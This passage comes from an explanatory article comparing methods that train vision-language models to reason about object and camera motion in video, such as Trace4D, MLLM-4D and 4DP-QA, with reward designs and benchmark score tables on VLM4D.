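Here X(t) is the point's position in three dimensions, T is the camera's position and orientation, K describes the lens, and Π projects the point onto the picture. In the earlier example of a person walking right while the camera shifts and turns, ordinary tracking follows the person 76 pixels to the left, but the correct true-motion answer is 200 pixels to the right.

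*Learning to Reason in 4D* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025; a different team from VLM4D's) introduces the DSR Suite, which applies the same idea to ordinary web video, where nobody has measured the positions. Software estimates the camera's path, outlines each object, and locates it by averaging the three-dimensional points inside its outline. Fixed rules compare successive frames and merge the results into an answer such as "keeps nearly constant, then becomes larger". A question may take the viewpoint of the camera or of someone in the scene. For the suite's test, DSR-Bench, people also corrected the 1,484 questions and answers.

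### Adding geometry to the model

Another approach gives the model extra features from a program that reconstructs scenes in three dimensions. Zhou, Chen and colleagues found that adding all these features improved answers about moving objects but made the model noticeably worse at general questions. Their Geometry Selection Module therefore uses one Q-Former to condense the question into a few tokens and another to select a small set of relevant geometry tokens based on them.

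When Cho and colleagues added a geometry encoder, L4P, to a model that they also trained on 4DP-QA, its score on VLM4D's synthetic clips rose from 73.3% to 85.4%, but its score on the real clips fell from 56.4% to 51.8%. They suspect that the real clips are too long for 32 frames to give L4P the dense video it was built for. However, according to the VLM4D paper, the real clips are three to eight seconds long and the synthetic ones about five, so the frame rates can't differ very much.

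### Writing or imagining positions before answering

A model can also learn to record the movement before answering. *MLLM-4D* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write the coordinates of the camera and the object at the start and end of the relevant stretch of video. In one example, the model puts the camera at 0.03 metres along the forward axis at the start and 1.17 metres at the end. The difference is 1.14 metres, so it chooses "1.2" from the options.

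Their two million training questions come from videos filmed with two lenses side by side, which makes it possible to calculate depth. The quality of these labels matters. After the first stage of training, the model scored 59.7% on VLM4D's real clips, compared with 56.2% when the team used depth estimated from single-lens video instead. The first 200,000 questions raised the score by 5.6 points, and the other 1.8 million added only two.

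In Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *4DThinker*, the model produces a kind of mental image instead of coordinates. The team highlights an object in a few frames with a coloured mask and compresses the vision encoder's features for each highlighted frame into a few vectors, z. During training, the model has to produce matching vectors, h, partway through its written reasoning, with the added loss

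1 − average cos(h, z)

When the model answers a new question, it feeds its own vectors back in as if they were tokens and receives no highlighted frames. A larger model, such as Gemini 3 Pro, produces the training answers about object movement from the highlighted frames. Highlighting makes the object easier to follow, but models of that generation often misjudged motion, so some of these answers are probably wrong.

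DynTrace, a 2026 method by Gao and colleagues, leaves the tracking to other software. Jang and colleagues describe it as building explicit geometric evidence when the model answers, instead of training the model to predict that evidence. As with the tracker that solved the shell game for Qwen3-VL-8B, any mistake in the tracks passes into the answer.

### Trace4D, step by step

Trace4D goes further than MLLM-4D by recording positions throughout the clip. Jang and colleagues take web videos from Koala-36M, the collection the DSR Suite uses, and estimate the objects' positions with similar software. They then train the model to answer in four parts:

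1. It lists each object's outline box and three-dimensional position at several of the 32 frames, along with the camera's position if the question needs it.
2. It describes what happens in the video.
3. It explains how the listed positions and the description support an answer.
4. It gives the letter of its chosen option.

The positions have no physical unit. The software divides them by an object's distance from the camera, so for a single object, 0.1 means about a tenth of that distance. Some questions use the camera's viewpoint at each moment, and others use the viewpoint from one chosen frame throughout.

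In one VLM4D clip, a black swan glides across a pond. The model wrote these positions along the left-right axis:

| Frame | 0 | 8 | 16 | 23 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | −0.076 | 0.009 | 0.081 | 0.151 | 0.223 |
| Change | – | +0.085 | +0.072 | +0.070 | +0.072 |

The changes are all positive, so the swan kept moving right. It moved 0.299 in total, or about 30% of its distance from the camera. The camera's listed position hardly changed, so the movement came from the swan.

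Training has two stages. First the model imitates 600,000 examples of position lists and about 69,000 complete answers. Reinforcement learning (GRPO, the method behind View-GRPO) then rewards correct answers, the required format, accurate boxes and two properties of the listed positions:

position reward = exp(−average error in position)

displacement reward = exp(−average error in the change between listed frames)

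The table shows how three wrong lists would score on the left-right axis alone, assuming the swan's positions above are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Wrong list | Position reward | Displacement reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right movement, but every position 0.2 too far right | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Swan stays at its starting point | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Swan moves left by the same amounts | 0.74 | 0.86 |

The displacement reward correctly ignores a constant offset, but it barely penalises a path in which the swan never moves or goes the wrong way. In the smaller version of Trace4D, each of these rewards has a weight of 0.15, so reversing the swan's path lowers the total reward by about 0.06, compared with 0.5 for choosing the wrong letter. The small penalty can still matter when all of the model's attempts choose the same letter, because GRPO compares the attempts with each other and scales up small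 differences.

Splitting the weight between the two rewards, rather than giving it all to position, produced modest gains. The smaller model's VLM4D score rose from 63.1% to 64.3%, or 22 more correct answers out of 1,816 questions. On the team's own test, it answered five more of the 1,200 questions correctly.

The positions the model gives are also imprecise. With a fixed viewpoint, its average error in the change in position between listed frames is 0.143, about twice the size of one of the swan's steps. Of the third of answers with the smallest errors, 92% were correct, compared with 66% of the third with the largest. More accurate positions may lead to better answers, or some clips may make both the positions and the answers easier to get right.

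### Gains on a method's own test and on VLM4D

The table gives each team's reported scores, in percent, before and after training. "Own test" means the benchmark the team built alongside its training data.

| | Own test | VLM4D, real clips | VLM4D, synthetic clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4DP-QA, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 46.7 → 81.3 | 48.2 → 55.0 | 35.3 → 56.9 |
| 4DP-QA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.6 → 84.3 | 52.9 → 60.6 | 50.6 → 73.0 |
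| 4DP-QA, NVILA-Lite-8B | 42.3 → 84.4 | 43.2 → 56.4 | 41.4 → 73.3 |
| MLLM-4D, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.3 → 70.2 | 43.3 → 59.4 | 45.6 → 49.7 |
| MLLM-4D, Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.3 → 72.7 | 52.1 → 63.1 | 52.4 → 54.4 |
| Trace4D, Qwen3-VL-4B | 38.9 → 79.3 | 57.6 → 60.1 | 48.8 → 77.3 |
| Trace4D, Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.1 → 79.0 | 60.3 → 59.1 | 55.7 → 68.1 |

The larger Trace4D model gained 38 points on Trace4D's own test. On VLM4D, it gained 12 points on synthetic clips and lost about one point on real clips (16 of 1,371 questions). The loss could be chance, but the larger model shows no sign of improvement on real footage. The smaller model answered 35 more real-clip questions correctly after training.

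The gains on synthetic clips are large enough to show that these models learned something about direction. A model that spotted the object but guessed its direction would score 55%. The smaller Trace4D model scored 77.3%, about what it would score if it identified the direction in half of the clips and guessed in the rest.

Jang and colleagues also ran other teams' models on both tests. The table pairs each specialised model with a general model of the same size.

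| | Trace4D's own test | VLM4D |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.2 | 44.6 |
| 4DThinker-3B | 41.9 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.9 | 50.9 |
| DSR Suite's model, 7B | 44.3 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.1 | 59.1 |
| MLLM-4D-8B | 47.0 | 61.1 |

4DThinker-3B beat the general model by almost nine points on Trace4D's test but trailed it by nine on VLM4D. On the synthetic clips it scored 24.7%, no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues report consistent gains over strong models in their own evaluations, so the test set-up may partly explain the low scores. Jang and colleagues marked responses wrong if they lacked a valid option letter, but don't report how many of 4DThinker-3B's responses this affected.

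### How much of the gain is learning the format?

A model can improve on a test by learning the rules behind its questions. Trace4D's test uses the same 20% threshold for distance as for speed, so an object that moves from 5 metres away to 4.2 metres away counts as staying at "about the same distance". A model trained on thousands of answers that follow the same rules learns this threshold, but knowing it doesn't help on VLM4D.

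Small changes to a test can disrupt a trained skill, even when the videos come from the same source. The DSR Suite's model was trained on the video collection that Trace4D also uses. Jang and colleagues largely reused the rules behind its training for Trace4D, but rewrote the questions and options. The model scored only 44.3% on Trace4D's test. It correctly answered 74% to 77% of questions about the direction from the camera to an object, but only 28% to 30% of those about the direction from one object to another, where chance is 25%.

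Some of the gain doesn't require seeing the video. Cho and colleagues trained NVILA-Lite-8B on 4DP-QA with every frame blacked out, and it got 55.1% on their test. Before this training, the model had scored 42.3% with the video. (The text of their paper gives 52.5% rather than 55.1% and names a different base model.) So about 13 of the 42 points that the fully trained model gained could come from patterns in the questions and answers, while the other 29 depended on the frames.

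Low starting scores can also inflate the gains. Yin and colleagues report that MLLM-4D raised Qwen3-VL-8B's VLM4D score from 52.2% to 61.0%. Jang and colleagues measured almost the same final score, 61.1%, but a starting score of 59.1%, which reduces the gain from nearly nine points to two. In their results, scores rose by about three points on real clips and did not improve on synthetic ones. Training may make a model's score less sensitive to the test set-up by teaching the model to answer in a standard form.

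The same thing may have happened on other tests. After training on 4DP-QA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved on all seven outside tests of vision and spatial reasoning in Cho and colleagues' study. Its largest gains were 27.3 points on SAT-Test and 16.7 on VSTI. But before training, it had scored well below the three-billion-parameter version on both SAT-Test (46.7% against 64.0%) and VSTI (25.9% against 41.3%). A larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at visual perception, so part of the gain probably came from fixing how it answered. The smaller model improved on four of the seven tests and got worse on three.

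### Do the coordinates help elsewhere?

Jang and colleagues trained four versions of the smaller Trace4D model without the reinforcement learning stage. The versions differed in what they wrote before answering. The table gives their scores in percent.

| | Trace4D's own test | VLM4D |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 38.9 | 55.4 |
| Positions only | 74.8 | 52.9 |
| Positions and reasoning about them | 79.4 | 54.7 |
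| Description of the video and reasoning | 73.8 | 59.3 |
| Positions, description and reasoning | 77.3 | 60.5 |

Reasoning from positions alone gave the best result on Trace4D's test but slightly lowered the model's score on VLM4D. Describing the video helped much more on VLM4D, and adding positions to the description raised the score by another 1.3 points, or 23 questions.

One reason may be that many VLM4D questions don't need depth. Zhou and colleagues, who built the DSR Suite, used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to judge whether each question could be answered from changes in the flat picture alone. It judged that 85% of VLM4D's questions could be, compared with 18% of DSR-Bench's. The exact shares are uncertain because they rely on a language model's judgments, but the difference is large.

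The reference frame is another problem, because Trace4D's positions don't record which way an object is facing. The question about the swan asked whether it was swimming forwards or backwards "from its own perspective". The positions show that the swan moved right in the picture, but a swan facing left and swimming backwards would produce the same list. The model got the facing direction from its description of the video, which included the wake that the tail left behind the bird.

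### What seems to transfer better

Training on 4DP-QA gave the most consistent gains. All three models improved by at least six points on VLM4D's real clips and by more than 20 on the synthetic ones. Its questions also overlap most with VLM4D's. They cover rotation, movement from an object's own viewpoint, and how many objects move in a given direction. Trace4D's test and training questions cover distance, direction, speed and movement from place to place, but not spinning or counting.

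The results on synthetic clips, where every question is about direction or an absent object, also fit this explanation. 4DP-QA and Trace4D train on both kinds of question, and both improved a lot on these clips. MLLM-4D trains on questions about direction but not absent objects, and it improved little. Only about a tenth of the synthetic questions are about absent objects, so something else must also contribute, perhaps that most of MLLM-4D's question types are about distance.

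This comparison is inconclusive because the methods also differ in base model, amount of data and how much of the model they retrain. A cleaner test would remove one type of question at a time from a single training set and check which VLM4D scores fall.

Cho and colleagues ran one experiment of this kind, replacing a fifth of their ordinary questions with true-motion tracking. The three models' VLM4D scores rose by 1.7 to 5.2 points. The team credits the new task with helping models cope with camera movement, but the gains came almost entirely from the synthetic clips, where scores rose by 7 to 17 points. On the real clips, which include all of VLM4D's head-camera footage, scores rose by 0.1 to 1.5 points.

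They don't publish separate scores for first-person and third-person clips, and neither do Yin and colleagues or Jang and colleagues. Two of 4DP-QA's five video sources are first-person, so we might expect its training to help most with video from a worn camera, but the combined scores could hide a gain on one viewpoint and a loss on the other.
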